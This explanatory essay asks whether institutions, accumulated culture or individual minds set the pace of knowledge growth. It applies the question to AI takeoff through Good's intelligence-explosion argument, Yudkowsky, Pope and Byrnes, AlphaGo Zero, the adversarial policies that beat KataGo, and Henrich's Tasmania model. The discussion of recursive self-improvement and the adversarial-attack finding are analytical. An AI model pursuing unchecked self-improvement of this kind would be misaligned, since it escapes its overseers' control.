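# Do institutions or individual minds set the pace of knowledge growth, and what follows for AI progress?

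## What it means to say that institutions set the pace

Historians, economists and students of human evolution disagree about what sets the pace of knowledge growth. They have to explain why income per person in England and Sweden rose and fell between 1300 and 1700 with almost no long-run growth, even though those centuries brought the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Since the early nineteenth century it has grown by 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, which roughly doubles a person's income over a working life. These figures come from the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the popular background to that year's economics prize.

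There are three broad answers to what sets the pace of knowledge growth. The first is individual intelligence, which would mean that knowledge grows fastest when and where exceptionally able people work. The second is accumulated culture, the stock of skills and ideas that people copy, improve and pass on. The third is institutions such as universities, firms and governments, because they train, pay, equip and coordinate researchers.

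For a long time this was mainly a dispute about the past. It now also bears on forecasts about artificial intelligence, for a reason that goes back to the 1960s. Much of the dispute comes from people using one word for several things, so the terms need to be clarified before we discuss AI.

### Knowledge, minds and institutions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, divides "useful knowledge" into two kinds. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature and so shows why something works. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, drawings and recipes that tell people what to do. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis had only the second kind. He realised in the nineteenth century that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not show that bacteria were the reason. The Nobel Prize background suggests that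 his idea might have caught on sooner if he had. Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter designs failed because nobody had the practical and technical knowledge to build from them.

Knowledge grows, then, when someone adds either kind to the stock that others can draw on. This can happen without people getting richer. Incomes were flat from 1300 to 1700 even though people made real discoveries, so income is a poor measure of knowledge for those centuries, and arguments that equate the two deserve some suspicion.

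Intelligence has no agreed definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found that intelligence is usually defined as a property of an individual agent (anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals), and that it relates to how well the agent succeeds and adapts to new goals and surroundings. For questions about knowledge, it is more useful to define individual intelligence narrowly, as the ability of one mind, human or artificial, to solve many kinds of problem with given tools and knowledge. This definition holds tools and knowledge fixed because otherwise an engineer would count as more intelligent just for having a calculator.

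The word "one" matters too, because if a country counts as a mind, we can no longer ask whether minds or institutions set the pace. In *The other superintelligence*, DeWitt argues that a human collective really is an intelligent agent, since no reasonable definition would exclude it. DeWitt may well be right about the definitions. Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, would probably include a well-run company.

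Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defined institutions as systems of established social rules that structure how people deal with one another. This includes language, money and table manners as well as firms, which is too broad for this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* mainly covers organizations and systems of organizations. These are made up of interdependent roles, each with its own tasks and rules, and they typically last for generations. Following this narrower usage, an institution here is a set of roles, rules and shared resources that outlives its members, such as a university, a firm, a journal, a market or a funding agency. For example, when a chemistry professor retires, the university keeps the chair, the laboratory and the reading list.

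Under this definition, institutions could set the pace by slowing knowledge growth as easily as by speeding it up, since they both constrain and enable, as Hodgson points out. Refereeing, for example, delays a scientific paper, but it is also part of why strangers trust the result. Institutions also can't be perfectly separated from their members. The British government during the Second World War reflected Winston Churchill's character to some extent, and plenty of laboratories are like their founders.

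A crowd is less than an institution. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) reports that Galton threw out 13 defective or illegible cards, ranked the other 787 guesses and took the median, 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds. The median was close, but the visitors had no roles and did not depend on one another's work. The philosopher Peter French calls such a group an aggregate, "merely a collection of people", and contrasts it with a conglomerate, an organization whose identity is not determined solely by who its members are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) uses French's distinction to separate groups that can act from mere collections of people.

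A crowd can estimate a single number very well and still do badly with a set of connected claims. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. But when the median of each figure is taken separately, the medians for output per worker and number of workers multiply to 2,756 billion euros, while the median for total output is 2,900 billion. Science consists largely of connected claims, so somebody has to notice and resolve inconsistencies like this one. Anyone who does that regularly, such as an editor or a committee chair, already has a role in an institution.

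Culture is broader than any institution. It includes everything people learn from one another, such as recipes, counting rhymes and ways of chipping flint, and much of it passes from person to person with nobody in charge. Hodgson and many sociologists call language an institution, but English has no officeholders, and language fits better under culture when the question is whether universities and governments set the pace.

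### Three meanings of "determines"

The claim that institutions set the pace of knowledge growth could mean that they are a *precondition*, without which knowledge would not grow at all. It could also mean that they are the *binding constraint*, the input that would speed growth most if there were more of it now. Or it could mean that they are the *source of variation*, the reason knowledge grew faster in one place or period than in another. People move between these meanings without noticing, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

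Take a laboratory with ten researchers and one electron microscope. Each researcher can prepare one sample a week, and the microscope can image four. The laboratory's weekly output is the smaller of two numbers:

samples per week = min(researchers × 1, microscopes × 4)

The lab needs both researchers and a microscope to finish anything, but only the microscope limits its output, which is four samples a week. An eleventh researcher would only lengthen the queue, and so would replacing the ten with cleverer people who prepared samples twice as fast. A second microscope would double output to eight. With a third, the microscopes could handle twelve samples a week, but the ten researchers would still prepare only ten, so the number of researchers would become the limit. A fourth microscope would then be a waste of money, while another researcher would add one sample a week.

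The formula treats four samples per microscope as fixed, which is a serious oversimplification. A clever enough researcher might find a way to image eight, or work out in advance which four are worth looking at. Intelligence would then have loosened a constraint that looked like a shortage of equipment. People who stress minds and people who stress institutions disagree partly about how often this is possible.

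Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued in *Growth Diagnostics* that governments of developing countries can seldom fix everything at once, so they should look for the binding constraint, the one whose removal would have the largest direct effect on growth. They expected it to differ from country to country. They added that the biggest distortion in an economy need not be the binding constraint. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily might gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax if few people want to invest. Science could easily work the same way. Every researcher in a field might complain about slow grant reviews when something else is holding the field back.

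A source of variation can differ from a binding constraint. Suppose two laboratories each have ten researchers and one microscope. A skilled operator in the first gets five samples a week out of the machine, while a less skilled operator in the second gets three. The difference in output is due entirely to the operators' skill. Yet a second microscope would speed up the slower laboratory more than training would, because it would add three samples a week even at the slower operator's rate, while training that operator to the better standard would add two.

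The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), using the case of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to ask how much of the wall each man built. Researchers often ask instead what explains the *differences* among many cases. That is a sensible question, but the answer holds only for the mix of cases they studied. It is also a bad guide to intervention, because even if differences in a trait come entirely from genes in one population, a simple change in the environment may still alter the trait completely. Lewontin's warning also applies to the comparisons between countries and centuries that supply much of the evidence about institutions.

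The Nobel Prize background contains all three kinds of claim within a few pages. Mokyr argues that sustained growth needs a society open to change, which is a claim about a precondition. He also argues that such growth began in Britain because Britain had many skilled artisans and engineers who could turn designs into products, which is a claim about a source of variation. One explanation for the recent slowdown in growth, based on a model by the other two laureates, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, is that some companies have become too dominant. This comes close to identifying a binding constraint, since it implies that a lack of competition is now holding growth back.

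So a person can consistently believe that modern physics could not exist without universities, that another dozen universities would do nothing for it, and that some countries do better at physics because of the talent they have. That person will agree that "institutions matter" but disagree with most of the conclusions people want to draw from it.

### What a person can do and what a civilization can do

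Saying that people can do more than they used to could also mean two things: that they are more intelligent, or that they have better methods to learn from. A competent eighteen-year-old can find the area under a curve in a couple of minutes with a textbook rule. Nobody could have done it that way in 1600, because Newton and Leibniz had not yet worked out calculus. The student is not more intelligent than Archimedes, who would presumably do better with the same textbook.

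A civilization gains knowledge when somebody works out calculus and writes it down where others can find it. Teaching calculus to another million students changes what those students can do but adds nothing that year to what the civilization knows, though it may add a lot later if some of them go into research. A civilization's knowledge can also grow beyond what any one person can do. Nobody could make a modern computer chip alone from raw materials, yet chips keep improving. Literacy changes what each reader can do and also lets a society keep knowledge after the people who had it die.

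Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. On their account, human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. Not every psychologist would separate the two so sharply. Anne Anastasi, in a definition collected by Legg and Hutter, describes intelligence as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance "within a particular culture". By that standard, learning to read probably makes someone more intelligent.

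Even if Jebari and Lundborg are right, intelligence could still set the pace. A factor that stayed the same cannot explain why knowledge grew faster in 1900 than in 900, but it could have been the binding constraint in both periods, just as the single microscope was in both laboratories. This is hard to settle from history alone, because nobody has seen what a large jump in individual intelligence would do.

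### Good's machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the original machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

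For decades nobody could test the idea on machines, so people looked at how knowledge had grown among humans, and an old argument about history became evidence about machines that did not yet exist. Good's step from better designers to faster progress depends on the assumption that the designers' intelligence is the binding constraint on designing machines. If it is, more intelligence should make progress take off. If culture or institutions are the constraint instead, a brilliant machine would be stuck like the ten clever researchers queuing for one microscope, at least until it found a way to improve the microscope.

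People have argued along these lines ever since. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered an essay in which Chollet had declared such an explosion impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* questions whether human software engineers are the main bottleneck, and argues that even if they are, a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy.

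More recent writing applies the institutional view to AI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses how AI might progress from roughly human generality to far beyond it. One route it describes is many systems working together, much as a research institution can take on problems too hard for any single polymath. According to *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the explosion has already begun in such groups, and the open question is whether people will build the "social infrastructure" to go with it.

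Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected machines to have an advantage over human committees, which have to communicate through slow speech. With tight enough communication, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He also wondered in a note whether a brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organization, as businesses and countries can. The definitions given earlier do not clearly settle whether such systems are individual minds or institutions. A thousand copies of one model that share a single memory look like one mind, but if the copies also have separate tasks, a referee, a budget and a way to carry on when any one of them shuts down, they start to look like an institution. Their successes could then count as evidence for either side.

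## The case that individual intelligence sets the pace

Francis Galton, who later wrote up the ox-weighing competition, made the case for individual minds about a century before Good imagined his machine. For *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he studied the family trees of eminent judges, statesmen, commanders, scientists and poets, and found that their close relatives were more often eminent than their distant ones. He estimated that only about one man in 4,000 was eminent, so he took the clustering to show that people inherit ability, and that those with enough of it rise whatever society puts in their way. But a judge's son also grows up with books and meets other judges, which could also help explain the clustering. Galton answered that the United States schooled more of its people than England did but, in his opinion, produced fewer first-rate books and thinkers. This is a weak answer because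 the two countries differed in far more than schooling.

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, made a better argument in *Great Men, Great Thoughts, and the Environment* (1880). He was replying to Herbert Spencer, who had written that a society must make a great man before he can remake it. James drew on Darwin's view that the environment preserves some variations among animals and destroys others, but doesn't produce them. He thought society likewise takes up or ignores the ideas of exceptional people but doesn't produce the people. He asked whether Spencer believed that social pressures had converged on Stratford-upon-Avon in 1564 and made Shakespeare's birth inevitable, so that if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in the town would have had to bear a copy of him. James also thought a new idea dies away if the community has no sympathy for it. His account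 therefore requires both genius and a receptive society, and it doesn't show which is usually in short supply.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good moved the argument from exceptional people to a hypothetical mind. His three-sentence paragraph on the intelligence explosion leaves out some steps. With those steps included, the full argument is roughly as follows.

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
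2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore the machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. Some of those designs will be more intelligent than the machine that made them, and the gains will not shrink or slow so quickly that the sequence dies out.
5. Nothing except the intelligence of the designers holds back the design of better machines for long. (This is the premise that institutional critics deny.)
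6. Therefore intelligence rises very fast once the first such machine exists.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. A machine could out-design every human engineer and still fail to improve on itself, if the remaining improvements were hard enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one successor. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay, and without them the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the average to 1.0006, the level would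 have doubled every tenth of a second.

So a tiny difference in the return on each step can determine whether growth dies out or explodes, and the delay before each return also matters a great deal. An AI system that has to wait for a new chip factory before its next improvement is like Fermi's reactor, which had to wait for the late neutrons, while one that can improve by rewriting its own software avoids that delay. Yudkowsky adds that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he does not mean the comparison as an argument.

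An institutional critic could grant all this and still reject premise 5, on the grounds that ten cleverer researchers can't get more out of one microscope. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories shut overnight so that their researchers can sleep. If equipment were the constraint, they would keep it running, as astronomers do with large telescopes and physicists do with particle accelerators. He infers that thinking is the slow part in most fields. He concedes that doubling the speed of everyone's thought would not speed up astronomy, where telescope time is the constraint.

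This is decent evidence that researchers' hours are scarce, but weaker evidence about intelligence, because a laboratory short of hours could also hire a night shift of ordinary ability. Some laboratories presumably close at night because night staff are expensive or because the incubators can be left alone.

### Brains and what they bought

Defenders of Good's argument have no series of ever more intelligent engineers to study, so they look at the largest jump in intelligence they know of, the one between chimpanzees and humans. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a bigger prefrontal cortex, but their overall anatomy is much the same. Despite these modest biological differences, humans are enormously more powerful. They have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees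 depend on humans not to cut down their forests.

No number of chimpanzees would match the intellectual output of one human engineer. Yudkowsky concludes that someone with a fixed amount of computing power should use it to make minds faster, larger or, above all, better designed before using it to make more of them. I suspect this intuition is the main reason people believe that individual intelligence sets the pace, whatever they go on to say about growth rates.

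Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of hominid brains that improvements in how brains worked made additional brain tissue more worth the energy it used. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little extra reproductive success, later generations would keep the energy saving and brains would shrink. Fossil skulls show that brains grew instead. Economists call the same effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting gets cheaper, for example, people may spend more on it in total.

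The later steps in human evolution took no longer than the earlier ones. By Yudkowsky's figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Natural selection has no foresight, but it kept producing better brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. Yudkowsky then considers a mind that improves itself. Because the pressure for improvement would grow with every gain instead of staying constant, he expects such a mind either to get stuck early or to take off.

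He admits that the evidence is thin. Someone had to choose those three fossils, a fourfold increase in brain size can't reveal the shape of a curve, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Brain growth also shows that thinking helped more children survive, not that it increased knowledge. *Homo erectus* and its successors made broadly similar hand axes for more than a million years while their brains grew. If returns to intelligence were high throughout, they took a very long time to show up in technique.

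### A better brain or the start of culture

The hand axes better fit another reading of the chimpanzee comparison, in which the biological change mattered mainly because it let people pass on what they learned, and accumulated culture accounts for most of the remaining difference. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* distinguishes between general cognitive skills (such as memory and abstraction), social skills (such as reading emotions) and cultural skills (such as language, imitation and teaching). Chimpanzees are pretty good at the general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural ones. Parrots can form words well but have nothing like a language.

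This matters for AI because a species can start accumulating culture only once. If that start explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, a machine that exceeds humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees might gain much less from the difference than humans did.

Yudkowsky sets out this objection and gives several replies. One is that culture and intelligence depend on each other. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Another is that humans may have barely begun to share knowledge. They communicate slowly and can't copy a skill from one head to another or produce a thousand Einsteins, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and share what they know.

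But a little transmission might be worth nearly as much as perfect transmission. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a thousand beings that pass on 1 per cent of their thinking might outdo a hundred million that pass on none, but a thousand that pass on everything might still lose to a hundred million that pass on 1 per cent. He offers the printing press as a counterexample, since it only improved on writing and yet came before the industrial revolution. But it came long before, so at best it is an example of a slow effect.

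Quintin Pope quantified the cultural explanation in 2023. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learned is lost when it dies. If humans pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, the human jump doesn't require a sudden improvement in brains, because brains were already learning a great deal and most of it was being lost.

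Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste to recover. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarizes his view that training a model is more like one continuous lifetime than like billions of discarded ones. Language models are also trained on human writing from the start, so they never go through a stage without culture. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. But he expects neither to match the leap from biological evolution to culture, in a passage quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*.

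The arithmetic is only illustrative, since an update in a brain and a generation of natural selection are different units. The argument still holds, because it requires only a large amount of wasted learning. But AI may waste learning too. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, pointed out that what a language model works out during a conversation stays in its context window, the text it can consider at one time, and does not change its permanent knowledge. A model that solves a problem and then loses the solution is similar to Pope's animals. If developers find a good way for models to keep what they work out, AI could repeat part of the human jump.

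### Minds without a teacher

Byrnes's main objection to Pope is that passing ideas on is only part of what humans do. He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out with more and better mathematics than they took in, without receiving any new information. They produce ideas, select the good ones and build on those, and they can repeat this indefinitely.

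Byrnes is most interested in how people select ideas. They can test an idea against new evidence, but they can also judge whether it is plausible and fits with what they already know, an ability he calls discernment. Mathematicians used discernment to build their whole subject long before there were proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check each step of a formal proof. Discernment also improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

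Humans did the same with language, science and technology, without a more intelligent species to teach them and with brains much like those of people 100,000 years ago. Along the way they built universities, journals and companies. On this argument, institutions are products of intelligence, so AI systems with the same abilities could build whatever institutions they needed. Byrnes was writing about future systems. He thought the public models of January 2025 did not combine producing, selecting and accumulating ideas to any significant degree.

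Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language without a teacher. Until the late 1970s, most of them lived apart from one another and used improvised gestures at home. When new schools in Managua brought them together, the staff tried to teach them Spanish, but the children developed their own sign language, which younger pupils then made more grammatical. The lack of a teacher supports Byrnes, but the language appeared only after an institution had brought the children together, which required no knowledge of sign language.

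Byrnes's argument is very good evidence that knowledge growth requires capable minds. Chimpanzees would produce no physics, even with a university's funding. But it does not follow that minds are the main limit on its pace. Although people built every telescope, astronomers still have to wait to use them, so a shortage of telescopes can slow their research.

The age of the human brain is also evidence against intelligence as the source of variation in how fast knowledge grows. If people 100,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people now, something else explains why knowledge grows so much faster today. Intelligence may well have produced that other factor, but equally intelligent people took about 95,000 years to develop writing. AI systems would not have to start from there, since they could copy or use human institutions, but some of their speed would then come from those institutions.

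The mathematicians in the building would also rely on institutions. They arrive with perhaps twenty years of education and a shared notation, and a university has probably selected them for their ability in mathematics. People who had never learned arithmetic would take longer than a month. Byrnes's own account of how knowledge accumulates relies on institutions too. He writes that in a healthy science, the latest textbooks leave out ideas that turned out to be wrong, and the next generation learns from them.

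One of his arguments does bear directly on the binding constraint. He says that in any field, some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Often the data have already been published but nobody has analysed them properly, which he says happens all the time in his own neuroscience research. If he is right, better judgement would speed up those fields without new instruments. He gives no measurements, and studies of what happens when exceptional scientists die or move are a better test than anyone's impression of their colleagues. Still, the claim is plausible, and it covers a case that institutional critics tend to skip, in which the measurements have been made but nobody has understood them.

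### Two games

A game can test a single player against inherited knowledge or against a crowd. The AI company DeepMind came close to running the first test with Go. Its program AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started with the rules and no human games.

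AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. A search guided by the network looks ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and who won the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

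After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. During training, the program rediscovered standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later preferred some variations of its own.

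AlphaGo Zero is about as clear a case as there could be of one artificial mind overtaking a culture, though only the culture of Go. It learned without human knowledge of how to play, but its makers relied heavily on what people already knew about building such a system. Seventeen researchers wrote the paper, a large company paid for the chips, and the search method grew out of years of earlier work by other programmers.

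In the other game, played over the internet in 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, faced a "World Team". Yudkowsky reports that more than 50,000 people took part at least once and that about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

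Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their thinking poorly. Team members could not copy their understanding of a position directly into each other's heads, so they had to argue in words and vote. But he also notes that the team played far better than its strongest individual members, which favours organization. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forums during the game, while the team could not read Kasparov's thoughts, and he says this substantially weakens the evidence. It was also only one game, and most of the thousands of voters were not masters, so a small team of grandmasters might have done better.

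Go and chess have fixed rules, and the result of a finished game is beyond dispute. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because each was quick to play and ended with a clear winner. Clinical trials are too slow to run in such numbers, and two economists may disagree for decades about whether a policy worked. Byrnes similarly argues that AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess, got perfect judgements from its built-in simulator, and that nobody has an equivalent for law, military strategy or macroeconomics. Scientists also have to decide which question to work on, whereas a Go program is given its task.

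Formal mathematics is closer to Go, because a proof assistant can check whether a proof is correct. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, but that is no longer true. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. The proofs, which Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, include versions for the proof assistant Lean.

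Even in Go, a program that learns by playing itself can be left with weaknesses that an outsider finds. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong Go program that had learned mainly through self-play. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. Human experts learned its method and used it themselves.

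## The case that accumulated culture sets the pace

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. He had a hand-picked crew, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and when the food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. All 129 died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the anthropologist Robert Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Central Inuit have fed themselves and raised children in that region for at least 700 years.

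Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, treat stranded explorers as a natural experiment. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik, the Inuit who lived on the island. They had two years to work out how to survive there, but there was a lot to learn. To kill a seal in winter, a Netsilik hunter found a breathing hole in the ice and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, laid a bit of down over the opening and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He needed a harpoon with a detachable head and clothes warm enough to stand still in. The best clothes came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness.

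The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–04. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from skins, catch seals and handle sled dogs. His crew survived both winters and then completed the passage.

The comparison is imperfect because Franklin's 129 men needed far more food than the small Central Inuit groups did, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them. It also tells us little about how the knowledge grew, since it compares people who already had it with people who lacked it. Still, the fate of Franklin's men makes it hard to believe that intelligent people can quickly reinvent what a culture took centuries to collect. Amundsen's two winters also show how much faster it is to be taught.

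The history of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is a better test of growth. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in the 1850s and 1860s found no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), although fish were plentiful in the streams. The Polar Inuit remembered these tools but didn't know how to make them. About 1862, some Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been shrinking, grew.

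Byrnes imagined mathematicians who come out of a locked building with more knowledge than they took in. The Polar Inuit, however, didn't relearn how to build kayaks in forty years, even though they had a strong motive and knew it could be done.

### How a population invents things

Boyd, Richerson, Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna think these cases are typical. They think most useful knowledge is cumulative culture, which people pass on and improve over generations until nobody could recreate it alone. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich call a population that learns and innovates in this way a "collective brain". They argue that an innovation doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron.

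Muthukrishna and Henrich trace innovations to serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber by serendipity, when he accidentally brought some into contact with a hot stove, but he recognised what he had seen because he already knew about a rubber company's problems. Recombination joins previously separate ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population and travelled among islands, and each arrived at natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich take such multiple discoveries, in which two or more people independently find the same thing, as a sign that the ingredients were already circulating. The incandescent light bulb is an example of incremental improvement. At least 22 people had invented one before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made theirs a commercial success.

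These examples were hand-picked, and Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that nobody has systematically measured how much serendipity or recombination contributes. One could pick other examples to argue for the role of genius.

The kayak keel of West Greenland, which Boyd and colleagues describe, came from a mix of invention, copying and luck. When guns arrived, hunters found that a kayak veered off course while they picked up a gun and aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak. When that failed, he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their plates below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates happened to keep the kayak steady, and other hunters refined them over the next fifty years. Boyd and colleagues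 tell this as a story about copying and luck, which is fair, but Reimer had noticed a problem and tried two solutions before other hunters had anything to copy.

People can also keep up a useful practice without understanding it. In Fiji, food taboos stop pregnant and nursing women from eating fish species that often carry toxins. The women share the taboos but give different reasons for them. In experiments where an adult opens a puzzle box using some pointless steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. Copying every step wastes effort on the puzzle box, but it is useful when a cook has to remove poison from a root and nobody knows which step does it.

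In Mokyr's terms, this is prescriptive knowledge without propositional knowledge. Much of science consists of explanations, so evidence about kayaks and taboos may not apply well to physics.

### What governs the rate

According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, three factors govern how fast a collective brain innovates. *Sociality* is the number of people who can learn from one another and how well connected they are. *Transmission fidelity* is how accurately a skill or idea survives being passed on, and writing, teaching and simpler methods all raise it. *Cultural variance* is how much people differ in what they believe and do, including the different results they get when they try to copy the same thing. Greater variance produces more mistakes, but also a few improvements that others can select.

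Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) argue in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* that group size, accurate copying and diversity can each harm innovation as well as help it. Larger groups are harder to coordinate, accurate copying can make everyone think alike, and people who differ too much can't understand each other. The paper illustrates the last problem with a simple model in which each person has a fixed learning capacity *b*. Someone who studies *M* subjects reaches *b/M* in each, while a specialist reaches *b* in one subject but shares no subject with specialists in other fields. For example, a small town needs a doctor who knows a little of everything, while New York can support doctors who treat only one part of the kidney if other doctors there treat other conditions, such as broken arms.

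### Henrich's population model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned part of this view into a formula to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, with about 24 kinds of tool. Their neighbours across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards, though stone tools had improved slightly.

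In the model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation.

1. Copying loses something. A typical learner ends up below the expert by an amount α, the copying loss.
2. Learners' results vary, because they make different mistakes, guesses and experiments. The spread of their results is β. A few learners do better than the expert.
3. The more learners there are, the further the best of them is likely to be above the typical result. With the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses (a Gumbel distribution), the average distance is β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant.
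4. The next generation copies that best learner, and the cycle repeats.

Each generation therefore loses α through copying and gains β(0.577 + ln *N*) by having a best learner to follow. The change in average skill is:

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

This β is unrelated to the β that economists use for the fishing-out effect, in which new ideas get harder to find as people find more of them.

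Setting the change to zero gives the break-even population, *e* raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). For a hard-to-learn skill whose copying loss is seven times the spread (α/β = 7), the break-even population is *e* to the power 6.423, or about 616 learners. With 300 learners, the change is β(−7 + 0.577 + 5.704), so average skill falls by about 0.72β per generation. With 2,000 learners, it is β(−7 + 0.577 + 7.601), so average skill rises by about 1.18β. The two populations can differ in this way even if their members are equally intelligent.

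For an easier skill, with α/β = 5, skill rises by about 1.28β per generation even with 300 learners. The same small population can therefore improve its simple tools while losing its complicated ones, as Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania.

Because of the logarithm, each additional person helps less than the one before. Doubling the population adds about 0.69β per generation, whether it grows from 300 to 600 or from 3 million to 6 million. Reducing the copying loss by one β has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. If that reduction lowers α/β from 7 to 6, the break-even population falls from 616 to 227.

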